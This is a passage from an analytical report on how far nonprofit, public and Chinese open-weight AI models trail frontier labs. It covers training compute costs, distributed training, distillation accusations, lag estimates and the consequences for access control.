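| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 26.0 |

Olmo comes close to Qwen 3 on these tests, although Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens. Olmo is weaker in science and general knowledge, which a model mostly learns from the text used in the main training phase. Ai2 chose and ran the tests, so a neutral tester might rank the models somewhat differently.

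Longer post-training did not fix that weakness. Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to turn Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1, which would cost about $226,000 at the same $2 an hour. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* lists Olmo 3's launch scores as 72.5% on AIME 2025, 47.6% on IFBench and 58.1% on GPQA. The extra training improved mathematics and instruction-following a good deal but did not improve science.

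Ai2's comparison includes no closed models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, scored Olmo 3.1 Think at 59.1% on GPQA and 6.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, according to LLMBase's *ai2 Models*. Google reported about 92% and 37.5% on the same tests for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model it launched in November 2025. LLMBase also lists Olmo at exactly zero on three tests, including one of command-line work, which could be due to how the tests were set up or to the model itself.

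By March 2025, Ai2 had caught up with some older closed models. Ai2's *Language models* describes OLMo 2 32B, released that month (Ai2, 2025), as the first fully open model to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. It came out about two years after GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight months after GPT-4o mini. The lag behind the frontier was longer than eight months, because GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model.

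The size of the final training run doesn't explain the gap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. That is only about 1.5 times Olmo 3.1's 1.38 million, yet OpenAI reported a GPQA score of around 80%. OpenAI could draw on years of unpublished experiments and on stronger models that could help produce training material, and a nonprofit would lack both even if it raised enough money for the same number of chip-hours.

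### What outsiders can study

Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with the weights. These let researchers study why a model behaves as it does and check their explanations against the training data. In 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked Olmo 3 32B Think first in its openness index.

When a model solves a difficult mathematics problem, it may have worked out the answer or seen the problem in training. Researchers can check this with Olmo by searching its training data, but with a model released only as weights they have to guess. Ettinger and colleagues report that some models get better at mathematics tests even when reinforcement learning gives them false rewards, possibly because their earlier training data contained the test questions. Ai2 therefore published versions of Olmo that go straight from the main training to reinforcement learning, using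 problems from which it had removed any overlap with the earlier data.

Yuan He, a former research associate at Oxford, used Olmo to study how often names occur in training text. His team found that these frequencies can cause a model to treat two equivalent statements of a fact differently. Ai2 also mentions outside research on unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning, and the reuse of text from books.

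### The $152 million project

In August 2025 Ai2 won funding for OMAI, a five-year project to build open AI models for science. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. NSF's reason was that building powerful models costs more than university labs and federally funded researchers can afford. Four universities are also taking part.

Its computing cluster came into use in May 2026. GeekWire reports that it is outside Austin, Texas, where Cirrascale runs it for Ai2. It consists of Nvidia B300 systems, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, and serves both large training runs and smaller experiments. Ai2's announcement does not give the number of chips.

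OMAI's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year over five years. OpenAI plans to spend about 1,600 times that on compute in 2026. If the whole grant went on H100s at $2 an hour, it would keep around 1,700 of them running for the five years. That is about 15 million chip-hours a year, nearly enough for two projects the size of Olmo 3. The real number is lower because the grant also has to pay people.

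OMAI is only part of Ai2's budget, so the ratio overstates the gap between the two organisations. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. But if the foundation spent all its money on compute, that would cover a little over three weeks of OpenAI's planned spending.

### The departures of March 2026

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive since July 2023, left in March 2026. GeekWire reported that he wanted to do research on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told the site that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the big companies was the best use of charitable money. Hilf said the institute had full funding for everything it planned in 2026 and would continue with Olmo.

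Microsoft then hired Farhadi and two other senior researchers for a team that builds its largest models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, led both Olmo and OMAI. Meanwhile, the Fund for Science and Technology had come to prefer practical uses of AI to expensive research on frontier models, and was replacing Ai2's annual funding with grants for specific proposals.

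The fund's preference is easy to defend, because a few million dollars can pay for a useful tool for doctors or conservationists but makes little difference at the frontier. But it leaves fully open general models dependent on other funders, currently NSF and Nvidia. Nvidia benefits from having more builders because it sells chips to anyone who trains or runs models, and its support could weaken if it stopped benefiting.

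Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, left Ai2 later in the year. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo had been influential despite being far from the frontier, because graduate students and other researchers could build on it. He also thought fully open recipes for post-training were about as far behind as they had ever been, and "falling further behind". This is one insider's impression, but it fits the high cost of experiments that Morrison and colleagues measured. But Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to Ai2 as a research lead.

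### Smaller models at the end of 2026

Ai2 announced four releases in the week of 30 November 2026, and none was a larger general-purpose model. Olmicro is a set of five small language models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, that share a design and training recipe. Researchers can compare them to see how abilities change with size and over the course of training. Ai2 intends it to replace Pythia, which dates from 2023.

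DR Tulu 2 is a model that looks up information and writes research reports. It has only 4 billion weights, and Ai2 built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, according to Gigazine, a Japanese technology site. The many web searches its predecessor made during training cost about $5,000 per run. Ai2 removed that cost by replacing the live web with a store of pages collected in advance.

MolmoWeb 2 operates websites by looking at the screen. Training on real websites raised the success rate of its largest version, which has 27 billion weights, from 64.8% to 75.3% on one standard test. Gigazine also reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at complicated browser tasks.

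Ai2's Molmo 3 interprets images, and the larger of its two versions has 8 billion weights. ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* reports results from Ai2's own tests. Molmo 3 judged distances in three-dimensional scenes within the permitted error 76% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so less than 60% of the time. Gemini was better at matching points between pictures, and Molmo 3 was slightly worse than its predecessor at long videos.

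A small open model can therefore beat a frontier model at a task its makers concentrate on. This is useful to someone building a robot, but it is weak evidence of how soon a nonprofit could match a frontier model's general abilities. DR Tulu 2 also shows how much even a fully open developer may rely on a company that publishes its models' weights but not their training data.

### Apertus and public supercomputers

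ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion weights, and released it in September 2025. To train it, Switzerland gave the project a large share of Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* puts Apertus's training at about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 chips, or two months of continuous work. The training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, more than five times as many as the larger Olmo 3. Olmo still beat Apertus by wide margins in Ai2's tests. The scores for mathematics and programming exaggerate the difference, because Olmo 3.1 Think reasons at length before it answers and Apertus does not. Before any post-training, Olmo led by 61.9 to 39.7 in mathematics but only by 79.8 to 75.0 in answering general questions.

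The two projects had different aims. The Swiss team wanted its model to handle more than a thousand languages and to be trained without text from website owners who refuse to let AI developers use it. Neither goal counts for much in Ai2's tests. Still, the comparison suggests that a public builder can have plenty of chips and fall behind a smaller project with better data and training methods.

Singapore's national AI programme chose a cheaper approach. It trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a further 200 billion tokens to improve it in Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts this at about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly one-eightieth of what Apertus used. A smaller version, based on Google's Gemma, needed only 1,350 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at Ai2's hourly price. Singapore gets a capable model this way, but it relies on Meta or Google to publish the next model it can build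 on.

### The US research pool

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) divides American public compute among many projects. A federal task force proposed it in 2023 with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. NSF began a smaller pilot in January 2024, using government supercomputers and contributions from companies. The first round of awards went to 35 projects.

Kyle Miller and Rebecca Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated the pilot's capacity in 2024 at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the pilot had the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s. Researchers apply for time on particular machines, and awards vary by project, but if 400 projects shared the capacity equally, each would get the equivalent of between nine and ten H100s. That share is more than twice what the typical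 academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use, but less than a hundredth of the cluster that trained Olmo 3.

The whole pool could in principle have trained a model of Olmo 3's size in a few weeks, but it consists of separate machines in different places, and many scientists would have had to wait. A government with a few thousand chips has to choose between supporting hundreds of researchers with small projects and training one large model that many people can use afterwards. Switzerland spent two months training a large model, while the NAIRR pilot was set up to support many small projects. Even the full NAIRR programme would average $433 million a year, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

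### Training over scattered machines

Volunteers and small companies could also pool chips they already have, but the internet is far too slow for ordinary training, in which all the chips exchange results after every batch of text. Developers therefore put the chips in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way round the problem in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for a while, for example for 100 batches. The sites then exchange only the overall change in their weights. In simplified form, the update is

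θ_new = θ − η × average(θ − θ_i)

where θ is the set of weights that all sites started from, θ_i is what site i has after training alone, and η controls the size of the step. Every site then continues from θ_new. If the sites communicate once every 100 batches and send each number in 8 bits instead of 32, the traffic falls 400-fold.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents took part at once, and groups could join or leave during the run. The model performed about as well as Meta's first Llama models, which were nearly two years old, and usually worse than Llama 2. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, around one-eighteenth as many as Olmo 3's larger model and less than a thousandth as many as a frontier model.

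Prime Intellect's later models are better, but they are weaker evidence that training can be spread across scattered computers. INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, started from an Alibaba reasoning model with 32 billion weights and was only slightly better than it. Contributors around the world generated attempts at problems, and a central group of chips updated the weights. This division suits reinforcement learning because contributors only have to download the current model and send back text. INTELLECT-3, from November 2025, was much stronger, but Prime Intellect trained it on 512 chips in a single cluster, starting from a model by China's Z.ai.

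A larger run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 took and more than OpenAI used for GPT-3, but less than half of what the larger Olmo 3 took. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as models others had trained in one place with comparable compute. Training over the internet therefore seems to work at the scale of 2020's frontier models.

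### Arcee's 33 days

A small company can also pay for one serious attempt at training a model. Arcee AI, a start-up with about 30 staff, bet much of its remaining cash in late 2025 on an open-weight model called Trinity Large. According to Mint, the budget was roughly $20 million, and pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 B300s. That is about 1.6 million chip-hours, on chips more than twice as fast as Ai2's H100s.

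| Model | Paid for mainly by | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | donors to Ai2 | 1,024 H100s | 1.38 million |
| Apertus 70B | the Swiss public | 4,096 H200-class | about 6 million |
| Llama-based model for Southeast Asia, 70B | Singapore | 192 H100s and H200s | 76,000 |
| Trinity Large | investors in Arcee | 2,048 B300s | 1.6 million |

Arcee's budget is close to the $17 million that all of Olmo 3's H100 time would cost, so building a respectable open model from scratch may cost about $20 million. Frontier models cost much more, and Trinity Large trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many leading tests.

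Arcee had trouble raising money even on this scale. Joe Floyd, one of its investors, said other funds had told him that a successful Arcee would hurt their stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Investors also doubted that a company could earn much from a model people can download for free. Nvidia has become one of the largest backers of American open-weight companies, so start-ups and Ai2 both depend partly on its support. Arcee expects to close a new funding round and has agreed to build a scientific model with the US Energy Department.

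### Consequences for access control

A frontier lab that withholds a model faces little competition from these builders for some time. For a hundredfold gap in training compute, the lag formula gives 3.3 years at r = 4 and 1.7 years at r = 16. A nonprofit or public body could shorten the lag by starting from a stronger open model, as Singapore did, but only after another company has published one.

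These builders instead offer a model that, unlike a commercial service, nobody can take away. A model two years behind the frontier is good enough for many uses, such as sorting documents or answering questions in a minority language.

Independent study of models like Olmo is also valuable, but limited. Findings about how training data shape behaviour probably apply in part to closed models, which work in broadly the same way. But researchers can't use Olmo to find out whether a withheld model can break into a well-defended network, because Olmo lacks that ability.

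Pooled training could weaken compute thresholds and export restrictions on chips. These controls work best when a large model needs a large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. A threshold still applies to a training run spread over fifty sites, but a regulator would have more trouble noticing the run, and there might be no single owner to hold responsible.

A distributed training run of 10^26 operations would be far harder to hide than one of 10^24. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. At that rate, the smaller run needs about 290 chips, or 37 groups of eight, which a determined network could assemble. The larger run needs about 29,000 chips, or more than 3,600 such groups. The groups would have to cooperate for months over ordinary connections, and each would need enough memory for a much larger model. A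 government with several medium-sized data centres and good cables between them might still manage to hide the larger run.

Scattered training therefore threatens controls on capabilities that are already a few years old more than it threatens control over the newest models. It would mostly help people whom chip sellers and cloud companies refuse to serve, because anyone else who wants a few hundred chips can rent them in one building, which is simpler and faster.

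## DeepSeek and Z.ai: companies with less compute that release their weights

Nonprofits and public bodies train models that are well behind the frontier, but anyone can download models that are only a few months behind it. A small group of companies trains these models and publishes the weights. Most are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba. They have more money than Ai2 but much less compute than the leading American labs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

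### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but kept the weights and training details private. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so competitors could not simply collect the full reasoning and train on it.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a test of machine learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model and puts its release four months after the o1 preview. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same test.

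Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations. Its figure for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25, but this is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and needed little extra compute to teach it to reason. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, R1's training would cost about $9 million, roughly three times as much as the larger Olmo 3 model. DeepSeek's experiments would add to that cost. Epoch considers many claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

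If Epoch's assumption about o1 is right, DeepSeek had more than four months for most of the work. Nearly all of o1's compute went into GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, eight months before R1. Only the reasoning was new in September, and the reasoning method may have been easy to copy. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch's analysis, heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced it within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its actual lead was longer than the gap between the announcements.

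### Inventing and copying methods

Ho considers three ways for a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. It can invent better methods faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on the output of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the leaders, because a tenfold gap is still tenfold when both sides become twice as efficient.

DeepSeek follows the leading labs but also invents methods of its own. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already processed. Its version of reinforcement learning, GRPO, scores several attempts at a problem against each other, so DeepSeek doesn't have to train a second model to judge them. A company short of chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, while a leader with a much larger training run loses more if such an idea fails.

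Moonshot also claims a large gain. In a launch post quoted by Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, the company said that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. But K2 was a year older, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the whole field improved about threefold a year. Moonshot's figure therefore suggests that it was keeping pace with the field rather than catching up.

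Leaders also have advantages in research. They can run more experiments, and after adjusting for purchasing power, they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Google and OpenAI developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho concludes that followers are, if anything, likely to invent more slowly than leaders.

Followers do copy leaders' methods, as R1 and the academic rebuilding of AlphaFold 2 show. Lambert traces one published idea, a form of attention that uses less compute, from its introduction by academics in late 2024 to related forms in use at Moonshot and Alibaba by mid-2026. But leaders benefit too, because they read the same papers and can study their followers' open models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. In practice, it also has to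 find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on experiments.

Lambert is more optimistic about followers. He thinks catching up costs less than inventing the next approach, and that Chinese companies get more out of their money. They have also had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. That advantage may shrink as their models become popular. After it released K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand.

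### How distillation works

Ho finds the strongest evidence for distillation. The developer begins with a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, and sends them to a stronger model, known as the teacher. It stores the answers and throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the code or checking a result against a known solution. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

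loss = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gave to that token. This is the same procedure that developers use to train a model on ordinary text. The saving comes from the quality of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may need many attempts before it solves a hard problem once, whereas a distilled student starts from a worked solution.

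In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token rather than just the token the teacher outputs. Those probabilities contain more information, but a company that buys answers from a competitor's service usually can't get them.

Training a model on another model's answers can take little effort. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026. A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers or write new problems for it.

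DeepSeek tested distillation on a larger scale by training Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples. At around 5,000 tokens each, these came to about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a main training run. Epoch AI compares the results. The active weights column counts only the weights a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total, so the difference in size between R1 and the Qwen models is greater than this column suggests.

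| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 achieved most of R1's score on MATH but well under half of it on the harder AIME problems. The compute saved by distillation also depends heavily on the test. Ho estimates that a distilled model needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, but hundreds or thousands of times less on MATH.

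Evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3 did well against comparable open models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI probably distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

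Distillation also doesn't replace all other training. A model that can reason in many settings generally needs its own reinforcement learning, which requires chips. Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. He guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

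Within weeks of R1's release, OpenAI said in a statement that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Asia Financial, *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes much more detailed accusations, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Lambert has suggested that a typical exchange is about 10,000 tokens long, which allows a rough estimate of how much text each company could have obtained.

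| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total would be less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. That could still help with a particular skill, but it would hardly explain DeepSeek's general progress. MiniMax's total is large enough to matter, and Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

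Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and when Anthropic closed one, another replaced it. Anthropic linked the Moonshot accounts to the company by matching technical data to the public profiles of senior staff, and it compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. The post describes this evidence but does not include it. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips.

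Three American security agencies made similar claims in September 2026 and also named Alibaba. China's commerce ministry denied the claims and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice in a meeting with American officials in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm promise, according to The Straits Times.

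Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. How much it contributes to Chinese models' progress matters more for access control, and sources disagree about this. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, data and model design.

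Independent commentators are closer to the second view. Lambert argues that K3 is too good for distillation to have played more than a small part. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but he also says this doesn't come close to fully explaining K3's performance. Neither can see Moonshot's training data, but their agreement is still some evidence, because Mowshowitz is otherwise much less impressed by K3 than Lambert is.

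### How far behind the open models are

A common way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take a new open-weight model and find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to a combined index of difficult tests and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a version of GPT-5 from 3.4 months earlier. This lag is the age of the matched model, so it doesn't predict how long the best closed model at the time will stay ahead. It also leaves out any time that a developer used a model internally before releasing it.

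Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, using its own index of general capability. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of around three months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, puts the lag at 4.4 months as of September. It uses data on the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In Mozilla's fit, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length they can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

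5.5 × log2(1.74) = 4.4 months

In the same fit, open models double every 3.9 months, which would mean they are gaining on closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the report's result is close to Epoch's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, of how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days and Amazon's Ergo took 177.

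| Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average | May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3.1 months |
| Raschka, Ergo | December 2026 | 5.8 months |

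Most general measurements of the lag fall between three and six months, although specialised tests can give longer estimates, such as Epoch AI's six to seven months for cyber tasks. Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind overall and thought it was at least four.

### Why the lag is so short

These lags are much shorter than the lag formula predicts. With a constant budget, a follower facing a tenfold gap needs ten months to match the leader, even if the cost of a given capability falls 16-fold a year. It could catch up in four months only if costs fell tenfold in that time, or 1,000-fold a year. The required fall depends strongly on both the gap and the lag.

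| Lag | Annual fall in cost needed for a 10-fold gap | Annual fall in cost needed for a 3-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 times | 81 times |
| 4 months | 1,000 times | 27 times |
| 6 months | 100 times | 9 times |
| 7 months | 52 times | 7 times |

Few people believe costs fall 1,000-fold a year. A 27-fold annual fall is within the range of MIRI's catch-up estimates, and a ninefold fall matches the central estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues once cheaper hardware is included. The formula could therefore be roughly right if the real gap is closer to threefold or the lag is longer than four months.

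The available figures give little support to the idea that the lag is short because the compute gap is smaller for a single training run. Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, against a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. By these figures, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 15 times as much as GLM-4.7. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only slightly lower on Epoch's index, at 148.2 against 150.0.

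But a leader's compute also overstates what its result required. Epoch guesses that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times its figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. A follower doesn't have to repeat a leader's waste, so the relevant gap is between its own compute and the least a good team would have needed to reach the same level at the time. Nobody outside the labs knows that minimum.

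Distillation probably explains more of the difference. If it narrows a tenfold gap to about threefold, which is consistent with Ho's guess, costs need to fall only 27-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Growing budgets also help, because a follower that doubles its budget every year needs costs to fall only half as fast.

Standard tests probably also make followers look better than they are. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, and distilled models are especially likely to do better on the skills their makers selected than on others. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran K3's tests at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models used in similar tests. The research firm RedMonk found that K3 ranked third on one popular programming test but only tenth on a broader index of practical work, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese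 technology site @IT.

DeepSeek's R1 is an extreme case of test scores exaggerating a model's usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its scores. It describes K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its income. Test scores may therefore exaggerate the newer models' usefulness less than they did R1's.

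Suppose that distillation cuts the gap to threefold and that the lag in practical work is six months. If the follower's budget also doubles every year, costs need to fall only 4.5-fold a year to produce that lag, which is close to the older estimate of r = 4. This doesn't prove the formula right, since one can choose the corrections to fit. But it suggests that a tenfold lead in compute puts a lab about half a year ahead of a well-funded follower that can use its output, rather than the 20 months that the formula gave for a tenfold gap at r = 4.

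### Why companies publish their weights

Everyone else gets these capabilities only if a company that can train such a model publishes it. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on open models and earn nothing directly from the downloads, as Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* pointed out in August 2025. They hope to sell other things to the people who adopt their models, much as Google gives away Android and earns money from the services that come with it.

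According to @IT, Alibaba and Google use their open models to attract cloud customers, Nvidia to sell more chips, and IBM to sell consulting and software. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no large business of this kind to support them. Lambert, who has visited the Chinese labs, thinks they began publishing their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

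The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open models. An analyst at the research firm Omdia described open-source projects as a fallback in case the United States cuts off China's access to American technology. A state fund of about $8 billion supports several of the companies. In July 2026, the same week Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Lambert thinks this suggests that Beijing doesn't consider present models very dangerous, and he expects it to act if that changes. If he is right, the supply of open models from several companies depends partly on how dangerous Beijing thinks the models are.

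Companies also change their policies on releasing weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta later did not release the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and it released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, and it published the weights of one, Muse Glimmer, that August.

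Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but since mid-2024 has generally kept the best ones for paying cloud customers. In early 2026 it seemed to be becoming more closed, but days after K3 appeared, it announced that it would publish Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion weights. The licence limits commercial use of the largest version, while a much smaller one has few restrictions. Competition can push companies towards openness, as it did when Baidu abandoned its closed approach and named DeepSeek as a reason.

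Companies are also releasing weights later and with more conditions. Moonshot tightened its licence between K2 and K3 and planned to release K3's weights 11 days after the model. @IT reports that such delays have generally grown and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety reviews to commercial considerations. A licence won't stop a criminal who already has the weights, though it can deter a law-abiding company.

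### What it takes to run them

A person who downloads a large model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in about four bits each. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. K3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces the computation, but the chips must still hold the whole network in memory.

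To run K3, the makers of vLLM, a common program for running language models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for several machines of that size to serve many users. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four much older ones. Mozilla describes models like K3 as open, but says most people who have them can't run them.

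Smaller models need less hardware but are further behind the frontier. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server is about 10 points below the top score on a leading index, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier performance.

Most people who want to use K3 will therefore pay someone else to run it. In July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task in one set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. DeepSeek's most capable model cost $0.04. Prices can fall further once the weights are public, because any cloud company can then offer the model. One outside firm sold access to a small DeepSeek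 model for $0.18 per million tokens while DeepSeek charged $0.28.

Hosting companies can monitor customers and refuse dangerous requests, so some access control returns when users depend on hosted models. This control is weaker than a closed developer's, because a customer refused by one host can try another. A well-funded group can also rent eight suitable chips and run K3 privately. The hardware requirement therefore keeps individuals from running the newest open models in secret, but it doesn't stop a company, government or criminal organisation with money.

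### Withholding a model from distillers

If a company keeps its best model in-house, trailing competitors can't prompt it, collect its answers or use it to grade their own models. Restricting who can buy access is less effective. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, but it says they reached Claude through resellers.

The lag formula gives an idea of what this might be worth. If distillation narrows a tenfold gap to threefold, preventing it restores the tenfold gap and multiplies the lag by

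ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1

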